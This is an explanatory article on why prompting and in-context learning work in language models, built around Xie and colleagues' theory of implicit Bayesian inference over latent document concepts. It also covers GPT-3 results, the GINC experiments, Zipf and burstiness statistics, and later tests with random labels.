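# How the Pretraining Distribution Explains Why Prompting Works

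## What prompting is and why its success needs explaining

Prompting means getting a trained language model to perform a task by giving it text to continue, called the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces). A language model here is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build one by pretraining, which means running the network over an enormous collection of text and adjusting the weights in small steps (gradient descent) so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability.

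Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, treat the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The product has no term for translating a sentence or summarising an article, yet a model trained only on this objective will do both, to some degree, if the right text comes before the blank.

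### Four ways to prompt

The simplest method, which researchers call zero-shot prompting, is to give the model only an instruction. To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after a news article and had the model continue the text. "TL;DR" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and people often write it above a summary.

A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs. Using one demonstration is called one-shot prompting, and using several is called few-shot prompting. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

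The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations include the intermediate reasoning steps between the question and the answer. A demonstration might ask how many pens remain if someone takes two pens from three boxes of four, then write out 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 2 = 10 before giving 10 as the answer. The phrase "Let's think step by step" can have a similar effect without demonstrations.

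Tuned prompts are prompts only in a loose sense, because they contain no words. Inside the network, every token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. To sort film reviews into good and bad, for example, someone can place twenty extra vectors in front of each review and use gradient descent on labelled reviews to find the values that work best, without changing the model's weights. These vectors then do the job of an instruction.

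In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in the prompt, with its weights fixed. In-weights learning is when gradient descent stores information in the weights during training. For example, a model must have learned in its weights that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but it can pick up from the context that the user wants a nationality in one word.

### The mismatch

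Current chat assistants are trained further on instructions and conversations after pretraining, so it is not very surprising that they respond to requests. The success of prompting is much harder to explain in early models, which had no such training. Xie and colleagues point to two difficulties.

GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict the next token of ordinary documents. They never gave it exercises in working out a rule from a few example pairs.

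The prompts are also odd as text. A short Wikipedia biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt about Einstein and Gandhi moves from a name to a nationality to another name, so "German" comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", which is rare in a biography. Each line makes sense by itself, but the transitions between lines, and sometimes the formatting, make the whole sequence improbable under the pretraining distribution, the probability distribution over text from which the training data come. Xie and colleagues call this gap between training sequences and prompts a distribution mismatch. It matters because pretraining corrects the model only on the kind of text in the training data, so on sequences unlike that text, the weights could in principle produce anything.

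How unusual prompts are is debatable, since the web contains vocabulary lists, quizzes and tables, some of which look much like few-shot prompts. The people who built the early models made roughly this point.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested

GPT-2 came out in February 2019. Its training text, WebText, held slightly over 8 million web pages that OpenAI gathered by following links Reddit users had rated well. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that because this text is diverse, next-word prediction contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

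Radford and colleagues argued that a translation exercise is a sequence consisting of an instruction, an English sentence and a French sentence. A model that predicts every token of such sequences perfectly must also predict the French part perfectly, so the best possible next-token predictor is also the best possible translator on that material. They speculated that a large enough model would therefore begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in passing, because doing so would help it predict text. Their examples from WebText include a sentence that quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and gives the translation "I'm not a fool" in brackets.

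The results were encouraging but weak. After a context of English and French sentence pairs, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on translation from French into English and 5 in the other direction on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 at the time. But GPT-2's training data contained only about 10 megabytes of French, some 500 times less than such systems normally used, because its developers had tried to filter out pages not in English. On summaries, removing "TL;DR:" lowered the average score by 6.4 points, so the hint helped, although even with it GPT-2 only just beat a baseline that picked three sentences at random. These results don't show that the ability came from the demonstrations found in WebText. To test that, someone would have had to remove the demonstrations and train the model again.

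A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Its context window, the most text it could process at once, was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations of a typical task. The paper's scores show that demonstrations helped unevenly.

| Task | No demonstrations | One | Many |
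|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Romanian to English, BLEU | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Removing stray characters from a word, % correct | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards, % correct | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The most informative row is Romanian, where one pair of sentences nearly doubled the score and dozens more added less than a point. A single pair cannot teach a model Romanian, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already, and the demonstration must have indicated how to use it. LAMBADA looks similar. A passage can usually continue in several reasonable ways, and a model can't infer that the answer must be exactly one final word until it has processed a few passages with one blank each. A single example in this format produced a lower score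 than none. Brown and colleagues thought this was perhaps because the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

Removing stray characters is harder to describe as recognition. The test gives the model "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and asks for the original word, "succession". Such text is unlikely to be common on the web, though Brown and colleagues could not confirm its absence. GPT-3 could barely do the task without examples, and they concluded that it appeared to learn the task at test time. They also checked whether it had simply memorized its arithmetic answers. GPT-3 answered 80.2% of three-digit additions correctly after seeing demonstrations, and a search of the training data for 2,000 test problems found 17 of them.

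Demonstrations could also fail entirely. A hundred examples did not help GPT-3 reverse words, and 32 examples left it at chance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a new skill from scratch. They could not say where GPT-3 fell on it, except that the answer probably varied by task. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still listed how the ability arises in pretraining as a question to explore.

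### Data, circuit and algorithm

People who ask why prompting works may be asking different questions. Some want to know what in the pretraining text makes the ability worth learning. Some want to know the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Others want to know which known algorithm the behaviour resembles. Theories about the pretraining distribution are answers to the first question, and they can be right while the circuit is still unknown, although they use some terms from work on the other two questions.

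The concept of an attention head comes from research on circuits. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, networks with many small components called attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens by importance and carries information forward from the important ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once and the text now reads "Marie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely.

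The most common comparison on the algorithm side is with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(task | prompt) = P(prompt | task) × P(task) / P(prompt)

P(task) is the prior, the probability of the task before any evidence. The left-hand side is the posterior, its probability after seeing the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tasks are possible, naming nationalities and naming occupations, and that "nationalities" has a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If each demonstration is five times as probable under "nationalities" as under "occupations", the odds become 5 to 9 after one demonstration, 25 to 9 after two, and 125 to 9 after three, which is a posterior of 93%.

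How quickly this happens depends on how differently the two tasks behave, and KL divergence puts a number on that. For distributions p and q over the next token it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average amount by which a token drawn from p shifts the log odds towards p and away from q. When it is zero, the two tasks give every token the same probability, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Xie and colleagues build their theory on these quantities, but replace the task with a latent concept, a hidden property of the document.

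### What real text is like

Theories about the pretraining data must be based on facts about it, and two of the most useful facts come from linguists whose work was not about language models.

Burstiness is the tendency of a word to recur in clusters. If writers scattered words at random, each word would have the same chance of appearing at every position, and the gaps between its uses would follow an exponential distribution. *Beyond word frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) measured these gaps for the 2,128 words that occurred more than 10,000 times in about 200 million words from talk.origins, an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" both appear about once in 820 words there, but "theory" occurs in clusters separated by long gaps, while the spacing of "also" is much closer to random.

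They described the gaps with a single adjustable number, β. The share of gaps longer than τ words is

F(τ) = exp(−a τ^β)

where a follows from the word's overall frequency. A β of 1 means random scatter, and a lower value means more clumping. "Also" came out at 0.85 and "theory" at 0.46. Under this formula the chance of using a word again falls with the distance t since its last use, in proportion to t^−(1−β). Between 100 and 10,000 words after its last appearance, then, the chance of "theory" drops about twelvefold, and the chance of "also" only halves. Meaning mattered more than frequency. Among words with similar frequencies, "design", "selection" and "intelligent" were very bursty in this group, and "once", "instead" and "yet" were not. The main findings held up in books and political debates as well.

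This helps a next-token predictor, because a topical word that has just appeared is far more likely to appear again than its overall frequency would suggest. The 2,128 words are all common, but *Modeling Statistical Properties of Written Text* (Serrano, Flammini and Menczer, 2009) treats bursts of rare words in particular documents as one of the basic regularities of writing.

Rare words are most of the vocabulary, which is the other fact. In a Zipfian distribution an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank:

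f(r) ∝ 1 / r^α

*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) reports that α is close to 1 for words. If α were exactly 1, the second most common word would be half as frequent as the first, and the ten-thousandth would be a ten-thousandth as frequent. A few words like "the" fill much of any page, and words like "catamaran" make up a very long tail. Each of these rare words provides few examples for in-weights learning, but its occurrences cluster in bursts, so the preceding text is a good guide to it. Later training experiments test whether this combination encourages learning from context.

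Zipf's law is only approximate. Piantadosi noticed that the usual graphs estimate a word's rank and frequency from the same text, so the chance errors in the two are correlated and the curve looks smoother than it is. He took ranks from one half of a corpus of American English and frequencies from the other, found systematic deviations from the curve even among the most common words, and described the distribution as "near-Zipfian". In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg. One version fitted over 40% of them, which is impressive for such a simple formula but leaves many books that do not fit. An argument about prompting probably needs only the long tail, which nobody disputes.

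Piantadosi also stresses that a word's frequency is an average over very different contexts. "Dallas" is likelier in a discussion of Lyndon Johnson than in one of Carl Sagan. Written out, the overall probability of a word w is a sum over contexts c:

P(w) = Σ P(c) × P(w | c)

Programs that sort documents by subject start with the words on the page and work back to the topics that could have produced them.

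## Inferring a hidden document concept: the mixture of hidden Markov models

Topic models treat the subject of a document as a hidden variable and its words as evidence about that variable. Xie and colleagues applied this idea to prompting. Biographies and recipes continue in different ways, so a network predicts text better if it keeps track of what kind of document it is reading, and the clues are often many sentences back. Pretraining therefore rewards inferring a latent concept from all the text so far. Xie and colleagues proposed that the model makes the same inference from a prompt. On this account, the lines about Einstein and Gandhi give the model evidence about which kind of text it is continuing, rather than teaching it any nationalities.

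### Documents with a hidden concept

The theory describes text with hidden Markov models, which generate sequences of tokens. At each step, the model is in one of a fixed set of hidden states and emits a token that depends on that state. It then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A reader sees only the tokens and has to infer the states. In a toy biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". A model that usually moves from "name" to "nationality" will tend to emit a name followed by a nationality, such as "Albert Einstein" followed by "German".

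For Xie and colleagues, a latent concept θ is one table of these transition probabilities. Their imaginary author writes a document in two steps:

1. Draw a concept θ from a prior p(θ).
2. Run the hidden Markov model with that concept's transitions until the document is T tokens long.

The pretraining distribution is a mixture of everything this author might write:

p(o₁, …, o_T) = ∫ p(o₁, …, o_T | θ) p(θ) dθ

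The o's are tokens, and the integral is a weighted sum over concepts. The concept stays fixed for the whole document, so a clue about it in the first sentence still helps predict tokens in the last sentence.

Prompts are generated differently from ordinary documents. One concept, θ*, governs the whole prompt, but the hidden Markov model restarts from a new starting state for each demonstration and runs for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, follows each demonstration. The prompt ends with a test input that lacks its output. The distribution mismatch arises because, in this theory, the model never restarts partway through an ordinary document.

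If a model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, its prediction for the missing output must be

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each by the concept's posterior probability. The integral is the conditional probability that the pretraining distribution assigns to the output, so any network that reproduces the distribution must produce the same number, regardless of how it works inside. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "amortized" inference, meaning that most of the computation happens once, during pretraining, and afterwards a single pass through the network approximates the result of Bayes' rule without an explicit prior.

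### How wrong concepts lose weight

Write S for the prompt and n for its number of demonstrations. For any wrong concept θ, Xie and colleagues define

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S | θ) / p(S | θ*)]

This is the average amount, per demonstration, by which the prompt favours the wrong concept over the right one. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ | S) / p(θ* | S) = exp(n r_n(θ)) × p(θ) / p(θ*)

If r_n(θ) settles at a negative value, the exponential shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. Because the ratio of the priors is fixed, the wrong concept's contribution to the integral then vanishes, however common the concept was in pretraining. At r_n = −0.69, for example, each demonstration halves the concept's weight. The proof therefore requires showing that r_n ends up negative for every wrong concept.

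The demonstrations in a prompt are independent of one another, but the hidden Markov model carries its state over from each one to the next. Delimiters make this mismatch manageable. Only certain hidden states emit a delimiter, so the model must be in one of those states when a delimiter appears, and earlier text affects what follows only through which of those states it is. Xie and colleagues use this to replace the probability of the whole prompt with a product of separate probabilities, one per demonstration, with a bounded error at each boundary.

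The logarithm of a product is a sum, so r_n is now an average over demonstrations, and with enough of them it approaches its expected value. That value is a difference between two KL divergences. One measures how far the demonstrations are from what θ* would produce, which is not far, because only their starting states are unusual. The other measures how far they are from what θ would produce, and it adds up over the k tokens of a demonstration. In the limit,

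r_n(θ) < −Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) + ε_start + ε_delim

where KLⱼ is the average evidence that the j-th token gives for θ* over θ. The two ε terms allow for the unusual starting states and for the delimiters. The right-hand side is negative whenever

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Xie and colleagues call this the distinguishability condition. If it holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable output becomes the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

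It may seem odd that a prompt full of improbable transitions can work at all. The reason is that improbability by itself does no harm. Suppose the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is a million times rarer than an ordinary transition under every concept alike. The factor of a million then appears in both p(S | θ) and p(S | θ*), and it cancels. A boundary misleads the model only if it is more improbable under the right concept than under a wrong one. The delimiter error is a bound on that difference:

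ε_delim = 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃)

c₁ is the lowest probability of moving to a delimiter state under the right concept, and c₂ is the highest such probability under any wrong concept. The constants c₃ and c₄ bound the probability that a document starts in a delimiter state. A line break is a good delimiter because it appears in all kinds of documents.

### A worked example

Suppose the two invented tasks from before, naming nationalities and naming occupations, are concepts. "Nationalities" is the correct concept but starts with odds of 1 to 9. Each demonstration is four times as probable under "nationalities", but each unnatural boundary is twice as probable under "occupations", so each additional demonstration multiplies the odds of "nationalities" by 4/2 = 2. Suppose also that "Polish" has a probability of 80% after "Marie Curie was" under "nationalities" and 5% under "occupations".

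| Demonstrations | Odds for the right concept | Posterior | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 28% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 53% |
| 8 | 256 to 9 | 97% | 77% |

In natural logarithms, each demonstration adds 1.39 units of evidence and each boundary subtracts 0.69. If each boundary instead reduced the evidence by a factor of 4, the posterior would stay at 10% regardless of the number of demonstrations. With a factor of 5, every extra demonstration would lower the posterior.

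The example also shows why longer demonstrations should help. Each boundary reduces the odds by the same factor, however long the demonstration is. If demonstrations of twice the length favour the right concept by 16 to 1, each one multiplies the odds by 8 once the boundary is accounted for. Four of them bring the posterior to 99.8%, compared with 97% for eight short ones containing the same amount of text.

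The distinguishability condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the error terms are worst-case bounds. Suppose a boundary weakens the evidence by a factor of 2, but the best provable bound is a factor of 10. The condition fails because 4 is less than 10, but the posterior still rises exactly as in the table.

It can also fail because some wrong concept is nearly identical to the right one, which is unavoidable if concepts vary continuously. The model may then never converge on θ*. But concepts that are hard to tell apart also lead to similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error. Xie and colleagues prove two versions of this, one assuming that predictions change smoothly with the concept and the other that test inputs vary in length. In both, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k as the demonstration length k grows.

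### What the proof assumes

The theory depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family that generated the pretraining documents. A concept with zero prior probability can't gain any from evidence, so the theory covers recognising a task but not learning a new one. The second is that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, even on sequences as improbable as prompts. This is a strong assumption, because two networks with almost the same average loss could differ greatly on rare sequences. It also assumes away the earlier concern about what a model might do with text unlike its training data.

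The remaining assumptions are more technical:

- Documents come from hidden Markov models, and only special states emit the delimiter.
- The delimiter is not much more likely under some concepts than under others.
- The starting states in prompts are close to the states that normally follow a delimiter. The allowed gap depends on how far the best answer is ahead of the runner-up.
- Under the right concept, every hidden state can follow every other and every token can occur, so that no prompt has zero probability.

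Xie and colleagues wanted a pretraining distribution that was simple enough to analyse and for which they could prove that learning from prompts appears. Real language is not a mixture of small hidden Markov models, and they don't argue that it is.

### The GINC experiments

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" also trains networks on data generated from a mixture of hidden Markov models. The dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context Learning), has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each, about 10 million tokens in total. Each hidden state combines one of 10 entities, such as Einstein, with one of 10 properties, such as nationality. Each pair corresponds to a cell in a 10-by-10 table, and the model emits the token in that cell, a meaningless string such as "l" or "aw". The entity stays the same from one step to the next at least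 90% of the time, while the property changes quickly, much as a biography states many facts about one person. All five concepts share the table and differ only in how likely each property is to follow another.

Xie and colleagues trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture and 4, 12 or 16 layers. They also trained LSTMs, which are older recurrent networks that process text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Each prompt had between 0 and 64 demonstrations, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most probable token under the true concept. The results below are for 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens, over five training runs, with 95% intervals.

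| Model | Loss on held-out documents, vocabulary 50 | Accuracy (%), vocabulary 50 | Accuracy (%), vocabulary 100 | Accuracy (%), vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 | 67.4 ± 4.7 | 92.8 ± 1.9 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 | 84.6 ± 3.0 | 98.4 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 95.8 ± 1.5 | 99.2 ± 1.1 |

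The main result is that networks never trained on prompts could use them. Larger vocabularies make the task easier because fewer cells of the table share a token, so each token reveals more about the hidden state.

With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers have the same loss but reach in-context accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models may be better at in-context learning for reasons that the loss doesn't capture. The evidence is weak, since the intervals for the two accuracies overlap and the 16-layer model has no advantage at a vocabulary of 150.

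Training time may explain much of the larger gap between 4 and 12 layers. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, rebuilt GINC and trained every model with the same computation, so the 4-layer model made 20 passes through the data and the 16-layer model made 5. All their models with 4 or more layers then reached a loss of about 1.33, and they concluded that the smaller models in the original setup were undertrained. Their shallowest models do support the idea that loss alone doesn't determine whether a model learns from demonstrations. Two layers gave a loss of 1.348 and three layers gave 1.341, but only models with at least three layers learned from demonstrations.

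The LSTMs' lead is also disputed. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024), an LSTM scored below a transformer on GINC prompts whose demonstrations were 3 or 5 tokens long.

#### Length and order

Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length, as the theory predicts. For example, the transformer in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* scored 59.5% with eight demonstrations of 3 tokens each and 84.7% with eight of 5 tokens each. Even with 3-token demonstrations, its accuracy rose from 50.2% with no demonstrations to 65.1% with 64.

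That improvement shows how pessimistic the distinguishability condition is. The starting error is ε_start = log(1/c₈), where c₈ is the probability of the least likely starting state. GINC has 100 hidden states, so c₈ can't be more than 1/100, and ε_start is at least log 100. To satisfy the condition, every demonstration would have to favour the right concept by more than 100 to 1 on average (in logarithms). The demonstrations helped even though three tokens are unlikely to provide that much evidence.

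Xie and colleagues also ran a small test of demonstration length on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, the task of supplying a passage's last word. The test passages had 200 to 300 characters. Five demonstrations of the same length gave 69.8% accuracy, and five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7%, even though they matched the test passages less closely in length. Repeating the five short demonstrations to fill the same space gave 69.6%, so prompt length alone did not explain the gain. Ten different short demonstrations gave 71.4%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are only about a percentage point.

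The effect of order is harder to reconcile with the theory. Xie and colleagues took 10 sets of four demonstrations and tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orderings of each set. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. In the proof, the probability of a prompt is roughly a product over its demonstrations, which doesn't depend on their order. This variation doesn't contradict the proof, because the approximation allows some error at each boundary and the proof assumes far more than four demonstrations, in the limit infinitely many. The variation could also mean that the trained network doesn't compute the integral very accurately.

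With 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, GINC also reproduced the LAMBADA result in which one demonstration was worse than none. Accuracy dropped when Xie and colleagues first added demonstrations, then recovered as they added more. They suggested that the odd structure of the prompt lowers accuracy until the demonstrations provide enough evidence to outweigh it.

#### Three ways to make it fail

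The most informative experiments are those in which learning from prompts disappeared. All of them used the 4-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 50.

When the pretraining documents all came from a single concept, extra demonstrations made no difference. The theory predicts this, because with one concept there is nothing to infer. Pretraining on random transitions also failed, even though that data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. This counts against the simpler explanation that a model can handle a prompt as long as it has seen all the prompt's transitions before. The documents also had to have hidden concepts worth inferring.

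In the remaining test, Xie and colleagues kept the pretraining unchanged and drew the prompts from five new random concepts. Accuracy again did not improve. This agrees with the assumption that the right concept must be in the family, but it counts against the theory as a full account of prompting, since GPT-3 learned to remove stray characters from words, a task that probably wasn't in its training data. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates "skill recognition", selecting something learned in pretraining, from "skill learning", acquiring something new from the prompt, and classes this theory under recognition. Five concepts are very few, however, and later experiments found that models can handle new tasks after training on many different tasks, or on tasks built from shared parts.

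### Any mixture will do

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a good next-token predictor has to use context whenever its training data mix distinct processes. Their argument applies to any kind of process, not just hidden Markov models, and to any network architecture.

Their argument starts from the training loss, which is a sum over positions in the text. At position ℓ, the lowest achievable average loss is the entropy

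h_ℓ = H(X_ℓ | X₁, …, X_{ℓ−1})

which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains after taking all the earlier ones into account. A predictor reaches this minimum only if its probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. If earlier tokens carry information about the next one, a predictor that ignores them has a higher loss than necessary, and training will push against it.

For example, suppose every training sequence records the flips of one coin, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before the first flip, the probability of heads is 50%, and the uncertainty about the next flip is 1 bit. After one head, the posterior probability of the 90% coin is 90%, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits. With more flips, it approaches 0.47 bits, the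 uncertainty when the coin is known. A predictor without access to the earlier flips would stay at 1 bit. If all the training data came from a single coin, there would be nothing to learn from the earlier flips, just as in the GINC experiment with one concept.

Riechers and colleagues call such a mixture non-ergodic, meaning that no single sequence is representative of the whole source. Web text is like this, because a page is in one language and one genre, usually by one author. A model can rule out some of these possibilities at once and others only slowly. In their toy version, half the sequences contain "Mr. Dursley" and the other half "Mr. Wonka", scattered among filler words. A trained transformer was unsure of the name the first time it appeared and confident from then on. With two coins that differ only in their bias, each flip adds some evidence about which coin is being flipped,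 but a model can never be certain.

They also trained transformers on mixtures of N coins with evenly spaced biases, and the measured loss closely followed the curve they had calculated in advance. For large N, the uncertainty that more flips could still remove is about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ flips, so it halves each time the sequence doubles. When they gave the models a fair coin, the loss rose before it fell, because the first flip, whether heads or tails, makes a biased coin look more likely. A single demonstration could mislead a language model in the same way, which is another possible reason for the dip on LAMBADA, besides the odd format.

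The result is general, but it applies only to sequences from the training distribution, and Riechers and colleagues leave other sequences to future work. In-context learning here means that the loss falls as the text goes on, which is weaker than working out a task from a prompt. Their argument explains why a model learns to infer what it is reading, but not why the inference still works after the text jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

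### Guarantees with a finite number of demonstrations

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, keep the mismatch and generalise the proof. Their documents can come from any mixture of concepts that meets certain conditions, the model can fit the pretraining distribution imperfectly, and the number of demonstrations is finite. They define learnability using the "probably approximately correct" standard from learning theory. A task is learnable from prompts if, for any tolerable error ε and chance of failure δ, some number of pretraining documents and demonstrations bring the error within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is efficiently learnable if those numbers grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

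As in the earlier proof, the weight of a wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, at a rate that depends on the KL divergence between the concepts. The prior affects the number of demonstrations needed only through its logarithm. In the worked example, making the right concept ten times rarer, with odds of 1 to 90, would require only three or four more demonstrations. This may partly explain why a few demonstrations can identify a task that makes up a tiny share of the web. The proof also holds when the demonstrations have randomly flipped labels, because the inputs alone can identify the concept. This fits experiments in which random labels did little damage.

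Wies and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but one of them is much stronger than it looks. Within a concept, the text before a line break must be nearly independent of the text after it. For every pair of passages s₁ and s₂,

c₁ ≤ p(s₂) / p(s₂ | s₁) ≤ 1/c₁

The main theorem also requires the best answer to be more probable than any other by at least 4(1 − c₁²). Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so c₁ must be at least 0.87, which means that one paragraph may change the probability of the next by about 15% at most. Burstiness alone breaks this limit in real text, since a paragraph about catamarans makes another mention of catamarans far more likely. Treating "articles about catamarans" as a separate concept could account for this, but splitting concepts this finely makes each one rarer and harder to distinguish from its neighbours, so the other assumptions become harder to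 satisfy. The theorem is best read as showing that infinite demonstrations and a perfect fit aren't needed in principle, since it doesn't predict how many demonstrations GPT-3 needs.

They leave open what happens with tasks outside the pretraining mixture. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, partly answer this by treating the topics in the training data as a sample from a wider distribution of topics. They bound the average loss on new sequences and new topics in terms of the amount of pretraining data, the size of the model, the course of training and the length of the prompt. The bound covers a prompt on an unseen topic if the topic comes from that wider distribution. However, their setup assumes that prompts are generated in the same way as training text, so it also leaves out the mismatch between the two.

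### Whether trained models behave like Bayesian predictors

All these results describe an ideal predictor or something close to it. Small transformers can come very close to the ideal on simple data. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 12.8 million sequences, and the model's predictions matched the exact Bayesian predictions for a mixture almost perfectly. But the training sequences were prompts, so this result is little evidence about models trained only on documents.

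Arora and colleagues tested the idea on GINC by looking at the shape of the learning curve. If a concept m has prior ρₘ and gives each demonstration a probability Pₘ, a Bayesian predictor should assign the next demonstration the probability

p(next | n demonstrations) = Σₘ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ ρₘ / Σₘ Pₘⁿ ρₘ

They added a factor for how efficiently the model uses each demonstration and fitted the formula to their transformers. The fitted priors were roughly uniform, like the true ones. Longer demonstrations generally gave higher efficiency, as one would expect from the theory of Xie and colleagues. Given only the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative, a power law. When they fitted the complete curves, a logistic function did slightly better than their formula. They concluded that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible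 with the behaviour of real language models but that they had not proved it, because other formulas fit about as well.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue that it is not. Their test applies to data whose order is irrelevant, such as patients in a drug trial. Suppose a model has the results of 50 patients and predicts the result of the next one. It could also make up results for several more patients before predicting. The invented results contain no new information, so if the model is Bayesian in the relevant sense, the two predictions should agree on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In experiments on simple synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the property held when the models generated short sequences, but in some settings the predictions drifted as the sequences got longer. The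 models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian model's would.

This is strong evidence that these models don't treat the items in a prompt as independent draws from one source, but weaker evidence against the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the hidden variable belongs to a document whose order matters. Someone who knows that biographies go from name to nationality to occupation should not make the same prediction for the next word as for the one after it. A perfect Bayesian predictor of web text would have been trained on many sequences that drift, so it might reasonably predict that a list of coin flips or patients will drift too.

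## Random and reversed labels: tests of concept inference in language models

Researchers can compare a model trained on GINC with the exact Bayesian answer, but they can't do this for a large language model because nobody can list the latent concepts behind web text. They can instead corrupt one part of a prompt and measure how much performance drops. If demonstrations only help a model select a task it learned in pretraining, incorrect answers in them should reduce performance only slightly, provided the rest of the prompt still indicates the right task.

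### What random labels cost

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on six models, ranging from a 774-million-weight GPT-2 to GPT-3. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations from one of 26 classification or multiple-choice datasets. They ran every model with both a direct method, which picks the label that is most probable given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

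Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice, although its classification scores dropped by nearly 10%.

Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, where the model never has to produce a label. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was generally no better than giving no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the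 relation between inputs and labels, these models do not learn new tasks at test time.

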